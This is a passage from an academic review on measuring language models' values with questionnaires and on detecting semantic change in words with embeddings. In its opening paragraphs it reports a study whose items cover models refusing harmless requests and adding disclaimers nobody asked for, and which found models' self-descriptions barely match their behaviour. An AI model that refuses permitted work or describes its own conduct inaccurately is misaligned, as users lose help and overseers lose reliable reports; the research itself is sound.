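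Another possible cause is that the scales were made for humans and describe dimensions on which people differ. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 items about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. He gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers formed five factors, which he named responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. Each had an alpha of at least 0.93, and nearly the same factors appeared in each half of the data.

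He then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts. A panel of 151 people rated a subset of them, and other language models rated them all. The two sets of ratings correlated moderately, at 0.51 on average. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, though with 25 models even that could be chance. For guardedness, which had the most reliable human ratings, it was −0.14. Replacing the human constructs therefore did not make the models' answers match their behaviour.

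Didenko and colleagues cite similar evidence for values from STONIC, a benchmark that measures Schwartz values through several formats. When the same model filled in a questionnaire and completed situations in free text, the median correlation between the two rankings of its values was 0.04.

A questionnaire that fails to predict a model's behaviour can still measure something repeatable, such as how the model describes itself. The words in that description can change in meaning. A researcher could study this drift but would have little basis for presenting the results as changes in how the model acts.

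### Who the respondents are

Before testing models for measurement invariance, researchers have to decide what counts as a respondent. The choice determines what the latent trait can be.

| Respondents | What differs between them | What a common factor could represent |
|---|---|---|
| Many models | Training data, size, developer | A dimension on which models differ |
| One model with many personas | Descriptions in the prompt | What the model has learned about how people differ |
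| Repeated samples from one model | Random choices of tokens | Consistency within a conversation |

When many models serve as respondents, as in the studies by Meyer and colleagues and by Contreras, the trait belongs to the models themselves, but it is difficult to find enough independent models. *Position* notes that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them derived from a few pretrained ones, and that nobody has established what a representative sample of models would be. An invariance test between two eras would require a representative sample of independent models from each era.

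Personas are easier to produce. Sühr and colleagues had language models complete a standard personality inventory as 100 different characters. The usual five-factor model fitted their answers badly, with a CFI between 0.24 and 0.58, against a conventional minimum of 0.95. That minimum is hard to meet, since human data from a similar questionnaire reached only 0.71. But a more detailed factor model, which includes a factor for the tendency to agree, fits human answers acceptably or nearly so, and it could not be estimated from any language model's answers. Because no language model's answers fitted even when analyzed separately, Sühr and colleagues could not run a multi-group test of invariance. The alphas were again acceptable, at 0.70 or above. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) also found factors that were largely arbitrary and very different from those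 in people.

Later simulations have sometimes done better. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) compared simulated men with simulated women. The CFI was 0.954 for the configural model, 0.953 with equal loadings and 0.932 with equal intercepts. By the usual cut-off, the data passed the metric test but failed the scalar one. By contrast, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer as real Lithuanian employees and found that the answers used too little of the scale. On a measure of work engagement, ten of the models produced factors that matched the human ones no better than chance.

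Even a perfect persona result would show only that the model simulates human differences well, not what its own values are. The same ambiguity affects studies without detailed personas. Nguyen and Ahmad told every model that it was a human being, so their map may show how models represent a typical person's views. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) uses separate instructions to simulate a typical human and to answer "as yourself". *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) gives the model trait scores drawn from human data instead of written descriptions, so the researcher sets the trait rather than discovering it.

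Repeated samples are the least useful. If each item appears in a fresh conversation, the answer to one item can't influence the answer to the next, so any correlations between items across repetitions are due to chance and there is no common factor to find. If all the items share a conversation, the answers may correlate because the model stays consistent with what it has already written. Without personas, Sühr and colleagues found too little variation for factor analysis in either format. They created some variation by fixing the first answer in advance, but the five factors still did not appear. Contreras avoided the problem by weighting his repetitions so that 25 models counted as 25 respondents, however often each had answered.

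### Evidence that some measurement is possible

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, replaced questionnaires with ratings of single words. Ten open-weight models rated more than 100,000 words on qualities such as pleasantness, concreteness and morality, five times each. The researchers divided each rating into parts:

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

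Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\tau_i$ is the effect of word $i$ shared across models, $\beta_j$ is model $j$'s general bias, and $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ is noise in repetition $k$. The remaining term, $\iota_{ij}$, is model $j$'s particular deviation on word $i$. It accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, far more than chance would produce. A model's deviations on one quality were also easier to predict from its own deviations on the other qualities than from other models' deviations.

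This is good evidence that models differ in how they respond to content, and not only in how they use a scale, but it doesn't show that these differences reflect values. A model that rates "discriminating" as unusually unpleasant may have a different attitude to good judgment, or it may associate the word with prejudice. The model-specific share was smallest for pleasantness, at 4.8%, and largest for associations with gender, at 34%. Morality ratings showed a substantial general bias, so differences in models' average scores may not reflect differences in their moral views.

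Instructions can also move scores in the expected direction. *MindShift* (2025) used prompts to push models towards or away from the traits in the MMPI, a clinical personality inventory. Under strong prompts, large models shifted in the intended direction in 95% to 100% of cases. Their answers evidently can follow what the items say, but playing a part well doesn't show that a model has a stable disposition otherwise. The MMPI also includes scales that detect inconsistent answering, which identified models with unusable profiles. Value questionnaires could include similar checks. Measurements of values are repeatable to some extent, since models can keep the same ranking across languages even when their scores change, but a stable response bias could produce a stable ranking too.

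### Checks before attributing a difference to word meaning

Before a researcher attributes a difference between two models, or two groups of models, to semantic drift, the answers should pass five checks:

1. **Refusals.** The researcher should report refusals and invalid replies as missing. Sühr and colleagues recorded them as the midpoint, which turns a refusal into a neutral opinion. If one side refuses an item, that item can't support a comparison.
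2. **Noise.** The difference should be larger than the variation that comes from repeating the question, rewriting the instructions and reversing the options.
3. **Response bias.** Each item needs a counterpart that says the opposite. If one side gives higher numbers to both versions, the difference is more likely to be bias than meaning. Meyer and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative, which is to reverse the answer scale for half of the items, but they have not tested it.
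4. **Sensitivity to the word.** The researcher can replace the suspect word with one that clearly means something else. If a model agrees just as strongly that "a dishonest person is to be admired", its answer about a discriminating person probably doesn't depend on what "discriminating" means.
5. **Comparable respondents.** Both sides should consist of the same kind of respondent under the same instruction. For an invariance test, the factor model should fit each side separately before the researcher compares them.

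If the difference passes these checks and appears mainly in items that share a word, drift is a reasonable hypothesis. The researcher then needs evidence from outside the questionnaire about how each side uses that word.

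## Measuring change in word meaning with embeddings

Texts from each period are the most plentiful outside evidence of how people used a word. A researcher who suspects that the meaning of "discriminating" has drifted can collect sentences with the word from books of the 1880s and the 2010s and compare the words around it. Computational linguists automate this comparison with embeddings, which are vectors that represent a word, or one use of it, by the contexts in which it occurs.

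Embedding methods rely on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. Zellig Harris and John Firth proposed it in the 1950s, and Firth wrote, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." In *Computational modeling of semantic change*, Tahmasebi and Dubossarsky (2023) give the example of someone who has never come across the word "cat" but can work out a good deal about it from "a cat is meowing" and "I took the cat to the vet".

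The simplest embedding of a word is a list of how often every other word appears near it. "Cat" and "dog" get similar lists because both occur near "play" and "pet", while "car" occurs near "garage". Words like "the" dominate the raw counts, so researchers usually replace each count with a measure of how much more often the two words occur together than chance would predict.

Predictive methods such as word2vec start each word with a short vector of random numbers and adjust the vector each time the word occurs to better predict the neighbouring words. Tahmasebi and Dubossarsky compare this to words walking across a room towards others with similar meanings. Each occurrence moves a word one step, so a rare word may stop well short of the words closest to it in meaning.

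The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine.

### Aligning two periods

In *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) set out the procedure that most later work uses or tries to improve. They trained separate embeddings for each decade on texts in English, French, German and Chinese, covering up to two centuries.

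Vectors from two decades are not directly comparable, because each training run starts from random positions. The words may have the same relations to one another in both decades, but the whole arrangement can face a different way, like two maps of a town that put different directions at the top. Hamilton and colleagues therefore turn one space until it matches the other as closely as possible, a technique called orthogonal Procrustes:

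$$R = \arg\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert Q W_1 - W_2 \rVert_F$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ hold the word vectors for the earlier and later periods, one column per word. The condition $Q^\top Q = I$ allows only rotations and reflections, which leave the angles between words unchanged. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared differences. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, gives the solution directly. If $W_2 W_1^\top = U \Sigma V^\top$, then $R = U V^\top$. A word's drift score is the cosine distance between its earlier vector, transformed by $R$, and its later vector.

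This invented example uses two dimensions instead of hundreds. Every vector has length 1, so its angle fully describes it. "Taste" and "prejudice" are anchor words whose meanings have not changed.

| Word | Earlier angle | Earlier angle after alignment | Later angle | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| taste | 0° | 90° | 90° | 1 |
| prejudice | 90° | 180° | 180° | 1 |
| discriminating | 30° | 120° | 180° | 0.5 |

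The anchor words differ between the periods only by a 90-degree rotation, so $R$ is a 90-degree rotation, and after alignment both words match perfectly. "Discriminating" has moved a further 60 degrees, from near "taste" to the same direction as "prejudice". The cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, so its drift score is also 0.5. Without alignment, even the anchor words would have a cosine of 0, as if their meanings had changed completely.

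In practice, researchers don't know which words are stable, so they fit the rotation to the whole shared vocabulary, including drifted words. If the fit in the example included "discriminating", the best rotation would be about 109 degrees. The drift score of "discriminating" would fall from 0.50 to 0.24, and the two stable words would each get a false score of about 0.06. One drifted word among tens of thousands has almost no effect. But if a large group of words moved together, the fitted rotation would partly match their movement, making their drift scores too low and those of some stable words too high. Tests of measurement invariance have the same weakness when most items drift in one direction.

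Hamilton and colleagues first checked their method on 28 shifts that earlier scholars had documented, such as the movement of "awful" away from "majestic" and towards "disgusting". With word2vec vectors trained on Google Books, every shift went in the right direction and 89% were statistically significant. With the Corpus of Historical American English, which is much smaller but better balanced, 88% went in the right direction and 50% were statistically significant.

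They also asked which words had changed most between the 1900s and the 1990s, without choosing candidates in advance. Seven of word2vec's top ten words had really changed, compared with four of the top ten for one other kind of embedding and one for another. "Romance" appeared on one list because the scanned novels sometimes included advertisements. "Male" appeared on another, although its meaning hadn't changed, because writers had begun to use it in discussions of gender equality. Value words seem especially prone to this second kind of error, since people argue about chastity or authority in different settings from one decade to the next.

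### Distance without change

Hamilton and colleagues also proposed two laws. Under the law of conformity, frequent words change meaning more slowly than rare ones. Under the law of innovation, words with many senses change faster than equally frequent words with fewer senses.

Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, tested these laws on texts in which no word could have changed meaning. They shuffled English fiction from 1900 to 1999 so that every "decade" contained an even mixture of text from the whole century. If the correlation between frequency and change arose because rare words really change faster, shuffling should have removed it, but it was −0.748 in the genuine corpus and −0.747 in the shuffled one. In a more detailed statistical model, frequency explained 67% of the variation in change scores in the genuine corpus and 56% in the shuffled one, so a real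 effect may remain, but it is a small part of the original. The law of innovation held up no better, and a third law, which Dubossarsky had helped to propose, kept only a much weaker effect.

The reason is that two samples of text never give a word exactly the same vector. Let $x$ and $y$ be a word's vectors from two independent samples of the same language, both scaled to length 1, with the same average vector $\mu$. Then the expected cosine distance is

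$$E[1 - x \cdot y] = 1 - \lVert \mu \rVert^2 = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(x_i)$$

The first step follows because the samples are independent, and the second because the squared length of each vector is always 1. The expected distance therefore equals the sampling noise, which is above zero for every word whose vector varies at all. A rare word has fewer contexts to average over, so its vector is usually noisier and its distance larger.

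This makes it risky to compare the raw drift scores of two questionnaire items. "Chastity" is much rarer than "good" and could easily get a higher score for that reason alone.

### Temporal referencing

Temporal referencing avoids the noise that alignment adds. The researcher combines the texts of all periods and attaches a date to each occurrence of the target word, so that "discriminating" becomes "discriminating-1880" in one set of texts and "discriminating-2010" in another. The surrounding words stay unchanged. A single training run then produces a vector for each dated version in the same space, so the researcher can compare them without rotation.

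The undated context words serve as anchor items that put the two versions on the same scale. This assumes that the context words' own meanings have stayed fairly stable. If "taste" and "person" had drifted too, this would introduce error into the comparison.

In *Time-Out*, Dubossarsky, Hengchen and colleagues (2019) compared alignment with temporal referencing. They estimated real change by subtracting the average distance in a shuffled corpus from the average distance in the genuine one. With word2vec vectors, this estimate was 0.033 after alignment and 0.059 with temporal referencing.

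They also simulated changes in meaning. They randomly divided contemporary American texts into seven artificial time periods, then gradually gave some words the contexts of another word, as if they were acquiring its meaning. Control words became equally frequent without gaining a new meaning. A word counted as changed if its largest movement fell in one of the four steps when the researchers added new contexts, and as stable if it fell in one of the other two.

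| Kind of word | Guessing at random | Alignment | Temporal referencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 33% | 37% | 57% |
| Gained an unrelated sense | 67% | 86% | 91% |
| Gained a related sense | 67% | 78% | 78% |

Alignment identified stable words barely better than chance, and even temporal referencing wrongly flagged 43% of them as changed. Both methods were also less accurate when a word's senses were related. Drift in value words is probably often of this kind, as with "discriminating", whose two senses both come from the idea of telling things apart.

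### One vector for each use

The methods so far give a word one vector per period, which averages over all its senses. Contextual encoders, such as BERT, are language models that produce a separate vector for every occurrence, based on the sentence around it. A word in two periods then becomes two clouds of points, $a_1, \dots, a_m$ for the earlier uses and $b_1, \dots, b_n$ for the later ones, and the researcher has to choose how to measure the distance between them. Two measures are standard. Average pairwise distance (APD) takes the mean cosine distance $\delta$ over all pairs of an earlier and a later use, while prototype distance (PRT) compares the average vectors of the two periods:

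$$\mathrm{APD} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\delta(a_i,b_j) \qquad \mathrm{PRT} = \delta(\bar{a}, \bar{b})$$

Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) argue in *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection* that both measures can hide changes that affect only some uses of a word. They propose average minimum distance (AMD), which matches each use with its nearest counterpart in the other period and averages the distances in both directions. They also propose a symmetric version (SAMD), which allows each use only one partner.

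An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a word has two senses, and the researcher has ten uses of it from each period. The distance between two uses is 0 if they share a sense and 0.8 if they don't.

| Uses of the old and new sense | APD | PRT | AMD | SAMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5, then 5 and 5 (no change) | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 and 0, then 8 and 2 (a sense appears) | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
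| 9 and 1, then 1 and 9 (the main sense switches) | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.64 |

APD gives the unchanged word a higher score than the word that gained a sense, because it also measures variation within each period. AMD doesn't detect the switch at all, because every use still has a perfect match in the other period. "Discriminating" probably belongs in the last row, since both of its senses are old and the main change is in how prominent each one is.

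A researcher can also cluster the uses into senses and compare how common each sense is in the two periods. This depends on an encoder that separates senses well. XL-LEXEME, which Cassotti and colleagues released in 2023, is a multilingual encoder trained to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Across seven languages, Goworek and Dubossarsky found that its scores correlated with human judgments of change at 0.635 with APD and 0.643 with PRT, the two standard measures. General multilingual encoders reached only about 0.35 with the same measures. The best result, 0.694, came from SAMD after they reduced the number of dimensions.

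### Testing the methods against human judgment

The human judgments in such comparisons come mostly from *SemEval-2020 Task 1* (Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues, 2020) and its successors. The 2020 task was the first shared competition in detecting semantic change, with words from English, German, Latin and Swedish. The English part had 37 target words and compared texts from 1810–1860 with texts from 1960–2010.

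For the three modern languages, annotators read pairs of sentences that contained the same word and rated how closely its meanings were related, from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (identical). The organisers used these ratings to group the uses into senses, then calculated each sense's share of the uses in each period. Systems had to decide whether each word had gained or lost a sense, and to rank the words by how much the shares had changed. These two tasks can give different answers for the same word. The two main senses of the German word *Eintagsfliege* (a mayfly, or figuratively anything short-lived) occur in both periods, so the word counts as unchanged in the first task, but the shares of its senses changed enough for it to score 0.66 out of 1 in the second.

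Thirty-three teams took part. The best system got 68.7% of the words right in the first task, where always answering "no change" would have got 57.6%. This table compares the scores of the best ranking system of 2020 with XL-LEXEME's later scores, as Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026) report them in *Transparent Semantic Change Detection with Dependency-Based Profiles*. The numbers are rank correlations with the human scores.

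| System | English | German | Latin | Swedish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in 2020 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| XL-LEXEME | 0.76 | 0.88 | −0.06 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

In 2020, methods with one vector per word and period beat contextual encoders, which surprised Schlechtweg and colleagues. They suggested, among other explanations, that encoders trained mainly on other texts bring in information that can mask historical change. Encoders trained to distinguish word senses have since beaten the single-vector methods on the modern languages, though not on Latin. The English score, a correlation of 0.76, is uncertain because it is based on only 37 words, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.57 to 0.87.

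Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026) have since questioned the benchmark itself in *Evaluating the Evaluator*. They point out that it treats meaning as a list of separate senses, although change is often gradual, and that annotators agreed only moderately (0.52 to 0.60 in the modern languages). They also found errors in the texts. In one English sentence, the software that prepared the data had turned "without landing" into the noun "land", which was a target word. The official scores treat the German noun *Seminar* as almost unchanged, but Phan-Tat and colleagues found strong evidence that it had shifted from a university department to a course. *Seminar* was among the words that the 2020 systems ranked least accurately according to the official scores, so some systems may have been marked wrong for correctly detecting the change.

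A more serious problem for practical use is that the organisers chose the target words in advance. Umarova, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Current Semantic-change Quantification Methods Struggle with Semantic Change Discovery in the Wild*, examined a full vocabulary instead. According to Goworek and Dubossarsky's summary, many of the highest-scoring words had changed in topic or domain, not in meaning. The same confusion can inflate the score of any word a researcher has already chosen for a questionnaire. *ReFRAME or Remain* (2026) reports that even with a method that tracks the kinds of situation a word evokes, large shifts in context raised the scores of words that had kept their meaning, and some real changes barely registered.

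Researchers can also ask a generative language model to define a word in a given sentence or to say whether two uses match. Zichert and Simons (2026), in *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts*, see these models as useful for extracting information and helping with interpretation, but see encoders as still central to measurement. Goworek and Dubossarsky combined the two. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, write possible definitions of each word, then used an encoder to measure how close each use was to each definition. With XL-LEXEME as the encoder, the best correlation was 0.640, somewhat below the best result without definitions, but this method lets a researcher see which definitions the uses moved towards. A generative model may still interpret a sentence from 1880 in a modern sense, as may a model that scores historical letters for values.

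### What a score for one word can support

*Conceptual Change and Distributional Semantic Models* (Sommerauer and Fokkens, 2019) uses the concept of racism to demonstrate a further problem with studies of a few chosen words. Historians and social scientists describe a shift during the twentieth century from biological to cultural ideas of race. Sommerauer and Fokkens turned this into 47 predictions about pairs of words, such as "cultural" moving closer to "values". With the standard method, ten pairs moved significantly in the predicted direction in at least one of two corpora, and the nearest neighbours of "racial" also changed as expected.

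They then rechecked five of the positive findings with other embeddings and with control words, and only two held up. "Cultural" and "inferior" moved apart in two kinds of embedding and closer together in a third, all built from the same texts. "Races" and "immigrants" moved apart, but "races" and the control word "nurse" showed a very similar pattern, so the change may have had nothing to do with immigrants. Results also varied with the random starting positions used in training. Three training runs on the same texts from the 1900s agreed on only 11 of the 25 nearest neighbours of "racial". For the 1990s, with about 30% more text, the runs agreed on 18.

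A raw distance means little without such checks. On a small set of real words, Dubossarsky and colleagues found that aligned vectors gave an average distance of 0.34 for stable words and 0.47 for changed ones, while temporal referencing gave 0.21 and 0.31. A distance of 0.33 would therefore suggest a stable word with aligned vectors but a changed word with temporal referencing.

Suppose "chastity" has a distance of 0.42 between the 1880s and the 2010s (all numbers here are invented). Repeating the calculation many times with resampled documents and new random starts gives a standard deviation of 0.04. In shuffled versions of the corpus, the distance averages 0.30. The excess over noise is 0.12, with a 95% interval of about 0.04 to 0.20, so the contexts of "chastity" have changed. For twenty words of similar frequency whose meanings are stable according to dictionaries, the same procedure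 gives an average excess of 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The excess for "chastity" is only 0.6 standard deviations above that average, so it is no evidence of anything beyond the normal turnover of topics.

If the excess had been 0.30, the researcher could say that the contexts of "chastity" had changed much more than those of comparable stable words. The score still wouldn't show which sense had become more common, or whether writers had changed what they meant by the word or how they felt about what it names. A cosine distance also can't be converted into questionnaire points, so the researcher couldn't use it to decide whether to lower an item's intercept by 0.6 or leave it alone. The score also reflects only the texts in the corpus, which may differ from those used to train the model answering the questionnaire. The same limits apply when a researcher compares two communities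 instead of two periods.

A low change score can help researchers choose anchor items, because it is calculated independently of the answers. But it is weak evidence that a rare word's meaning is stable, because scores for rare words have large errors. It is also weak evidence of stability for an evaluative word, which may have become milder or harsher. "Good" and "bad" occur in many of the same contexts, so a word's tone may change a lot while its vector moves only a little.

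For the few dozen words on a questionnaire, reading a sample of uses is often a better use of time than refining the score. *SemEval-2020 Task 1* needed about 1,000 hours of annotation for 156 words, or six to seven hours per word. A researcher could draw from each period 50 uses of "discriminating" that describe a person, as the item does, and have annotators sort them by sense without seeing the dates. If 45 of the 50 earlier uses and 15 of the 50 later ones were favourable, the favourable share would have fallen by 60 percentage points, give or take about 15. That result is easier to relate to the item than a cosine distance, because it shows which sense a reader of each period would have met more often.

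## Whether shifts in moral language show changed meaning or changed attitudes

Sorting uses by sense works for "discriminating" because annotators can tell its two senses apart. It is harder to tell what has changed when a word still names the same thing but writers speak of that thing differently. In embeddings of English books from the last two centuries, "slavery" and "discrimination" both move towards words for wrongdoing in the same kind of way. Yet most people would say that "slavery" kept naming the same practice as opinion turned against it, whereas "discrimination" came to mean something new.

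Linguists count some shifts in moral language as semantic change whether it was the word's meaning or people's attitudes that changed. Phan-Tat and colleagues include shifts in connotation among the types of semantic change, such as "nice", which went from "foolish" to "pleasant", and "boor", which went from "peasant" to "an unmannered person". For measuring values, it is more useful to ask whether the word still applies to the same things. If it does, and writers judge those things more harshly, attitudes have changed. If it now applies to different things, harsher language around the word is not evidence that attitudes to the old ones have changed.

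### Inferring attitudes from old texts

Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2019), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, treat the movement as a record of public attitudes. They start from the Moral Foundations Dictionary, in which psychologists assigned words to the virtues and vices of the five moral foundations. These serve as seed words, labelled examples for classifying other words. In each decade from 1800 to 1999, Xie and colleagues average the vectors of the virtue words into one centre and those of the vice words into another, using the aligned embeddings of Hamilton and colleagues. The probability that a word with vector $q$ belongs to class $c$ is then

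$$p(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{-\lVert q - m_c \rVert}}{\sum_k e^{-\lVert q - m_k \rVert}}$$

where $m_c$ is the centre of class $c$. A word that is 1 unit from both centres has a 0.5 probability of being a vice. If it later lies 0.6 from the vice centre and 1.4 from the virtue centre, the probability rises to 0.69. A similar comparison with emotionally neutral words shows whether a word is morally relevant at all.

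On this measure, "slavery" began near the border between virtue and vice and moved deep into vice, with a drop around the 1860s, while "democracy" moved toward virtue. The books record the attitudes of published writers, who in 1800 included almost no enslaved people.

Xie and colleagues tested their method by removing one seed word at a time and classifying it using the rest. With embeddings from the 1990s, they correctly classified 90% of the words as virtues or vices. The scores also correlated at 0.43 with present-day pleasantness ratings of about 12,000 words, and roughly matched a 2013 survey on the acceptability of eight topics, including abortion. The researchers acknowledge that they had no correct answers to compare with for the words they found to have changed most since 1800.

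HistMoral, a newer system, starts from what people think of when they see a word. In a large study from 2011 to 2018, participants gave associations to over 12,000 English words, about 100 responses for each. Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, in *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, count how many of the $T$ responses to a word are moral terms, $M$, and how many of those are positive, $P$, or negative, $N$:

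$$\text{relevance} = \frac{M}{T} \qquad \text{polarity} = \frac{P-N}{2T} + \frac{1}{2}$$

If 30 of 100 responses to "smoking" were moral terms, 5 positive and 25 negative, the word's relevance would be 0.30 and its polarity 0.40. HistMoral extends the present-day model described in *Moral Association Graph*, which reports that such associations reflect people's moral beliefs across half a dozen datasets.

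Nobody has comparable responses from the 1850s, so Ramezani and colleagues estimate them from text. They build a network linking words that often occur next to each other in American texts of the 2000s, and give each word an average vector from BERT, a contextual encoder. They then train a neural network to predict the association scores from these links and vectors, and apply it to the texts of each earlier decade, back to the 1850s. This produces moral histories for over 20,000 words and phrases.

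The predicted moral relevance correlated with the human scores at 0.67 for 937 words not used in training, accounting for about 45% of the variation in those scores. For averages over 117 categories of words, such as diseases or crimes, the rank correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.57 for GPT-4o, a general language model from 2024.

### Why success on present-day data cannot check the past

HistMoral's estimates for the 1850s depend on an assumption that the 0.67 correlation doesn't test. If $m$ is a word's moral score, $x$ the pattern of its use in text and $t$ the decade, the assumption is

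$$F(m \mid x, t) = F(m \mid x)$$

This is the condition for measurement invariance, with patterns of use in place of the latent trait. The held-out words come from the same decade as the training words, so they test the prediction for new words but not for another time $t$. A word that often occurs beside "discrimination" in recent texts is likely to remind people of injustice, whereas in texts from the 1850s such a word might remind them of good taste. BERT also learned mostly from modern text, which could bias the estimates for old words towards their modern associations.

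Ramezani and colleagues ran historical checks. Names of diseases had higher moral relevance than random words, and names of political leaders had higher relevance than other first names. Countries and peoples had slightly higher relevance and more negative polarity in decades when they were at war. These results show that the estimates are not arbitrary, but changes in meaning or topic could also produce some of them. The estimate for "axis", for example, peaks in the 1940s and again in the 2000s, when George W. Bush spoke of an "axis of evil". In the 1940s the word had become the name of an alliance, while attitudes toward axes themselves had not changed.

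A comparison with opinion surveys is more informative, because the surveys recorded what people thought at the time. Ramezani and colleagues report that increases in moral association matched growing public concern in surveys. This check is not available for the decades before polling began, which are the ones that most need reconstructing.

Xie and colleagues repeated the seed-word test on text from every decade since 1800. Average accuracy in distinguishing virtue from vice was 89%, with a standard deviation of only two percentage points, so most seed words stayed on the same side as the rest of their list. This is good evidence against widespread reversals, but the test can't show whether words all became milder together or whether the words being studied kept their meaning.

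Some shifts in a word's moral associations probably reflect a change in its meaning rather than in people's attitudes. Xie and colleagues list "commitment" among the ten nouns that moved fastest towards virtue, from a category of harm to one of respect for authority. Older writers often used the word for sending somebody to prison, so its sense may have changed while attitudes to both prison and dedication stayed the same. Xie and colleagues attribute the rising moral relevance of "gay" to its newer sense. The shift in "democracy" may also partly reflect a change of meaning. In 1787, James Madison used the word for government by citizens who assemble in person, and contrasted it with a republic of elected representatives. An author who condemned "democracy" in 1800 might have approved of much that the word covers today.

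### The same movement as a change of meaning

Several of the same researchers have also interpreted this kind of shift as a change in meaning rather than attitude. *Evolution of moral semantics through metaphorization* (Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, 2022) traces how "discrimination" acquired its moral sense. In the 1820s, writers used it for telling physical things apart, such as rocks of different sizes, and its nearest neighbours included "distinguishing", "analogies" and "traits". Later neighbours included "undue", "unfair" and "prejudice". This shift doesn't show that people came to disapprove of telling physical things apart, because the word had acquired a new meaning.

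Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon*, applied the idea to the whole Moral Foundations Dictionary. They used essentially the 2019 formula but kept the moral and neutral centres fixed at their 1990s positions. They interpret a word's movement towards the moral centre as a change of meaning, and they criticise earlier studies, including the one by Xie and colleagues, for assuming that the meanings of moral words had stayed the same. Yang Xu co-wrote the 2019 paper, the 2024 paper and HistMoral, so the difference in interpretation doesn't come from rival schools.

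The 2024 study classed 396 dictionary words as changing and 290 as stable, but this doesn't mean that 58% changed meaning. The cut-off depends on the average change within the list, so some words would count as changing even if every movement were small. The researchers also chose words that are moral terms today, so words that have lost a moral sense since 1800 are missing. This makes a general movement towards morality more likely to appear. A historical database in which lexicographers recorded metaphors provides better evidence of that movement. Of 273 metaphors involving morality, 242 carried words into the moral domain and 31 carried them out of it.

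Concept creep concerns words that were already about harm. The psychologist Nick Haslam proposed in 2016 that such words have widened in two directions. Horizontal creep extends a word to new kinds of case, as when "bullying" comes to cover adults at work as well as schoolchildren. Vertical creep extends it to milder cases, as when "trauma" comes to include fairly common stressful events.

Vylomova and Haslam (2021), in *Semantic changes in harm-related concepts in English*, measured the semantic breadth of "addiction", "bullying", "harassment", "prejudice" and "trauma". They used more than 870,000 abstracts from psychology journals and a general collection of American texts, from about 1970 to 2017. For each word, they sampled up to 50 sentences from each decade, represented each sentence by the average of its word vectors, and calculated how similar the sentences were. They repeated the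 sampling ten times. Lower similarity means that the word appears in more varied contexts.

The results partly supported the hypothesis. In the psychology abstracts, "addiction" broadened steadily, moving from narcotics towards gaming and the internet. "Bullying" broadened in the 2000s but narrowed again in the 2010s, and "trauma" and "prejudice" changed little in breadth. Changes were usually weaker in the general texts. Vylomova and Haslam point out that their method can't measure vertical creep directly. They infer it for "prejudice" because words such as "microinsult" became closer neighbours.

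Even the horizontal results don't settle whether the meaning changed. Vylomova and Haslam describe "cyber-bullying" as a typical case of horizontal creep, but people couldn't bully anyone online before the internet existed. If "bullying" had always covered persistent cruelty by any means, its meaning didn't change when people began doing it online.

Haslam suggested that harm words widened together because Western societies became more sensitive to harm. As with other thick terms, a change of attitude may then have caused the change of meaning. Other causes are possible. Vylomova and Haslam cite experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people widened a concept as clear instances became rarer. This could happen without any change in how strongly people disapproved of what the concept describes.

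### What could tell the explanations apart

A change of topic is a third explanation, and it may look like a change in meaning or in attitudes. Ramezani and colleagues found that moral associations of products in the *New York Times* became more negative when prices rose, and the articles they examined discussed events such as a contamination of red meat in 2005. In such a year, "beef" can appear near more negative words without anyone changing their mind about eating it.

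A control word shows how much background changes can affect a measure. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (Baes, Haslam and Vylomova, 2024) separately measured the pleasantness, variety and emotional intensity of the contexts of "mental health" and "mental illness", and how often words about disease occurred nearby, with "perception" as a neutral comparison. In the psychology abstracts, the contexts of "perception" also became more varied and intense, and words about disease occurred near it more often. Perception is not considered an illness, so part of the trend for "mental illness" may reflect changes in what psychologists were writing about.

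These four kinds of evidence would help to distinguish the explanations for a word that names a practice or thing.

| Evidence | Attitude changed | Word applies to different things | Topic changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sampled uses refer to | Same things | Different things | Same things |
| Other names for the original thing | Move too | Need not move | Often move too |
| Texts of one kind about one subject | Movement remains | Movement may remain | Movement mostly disappears |
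| Explicit judgments of the original thing | Change | Need not change | Need not change |

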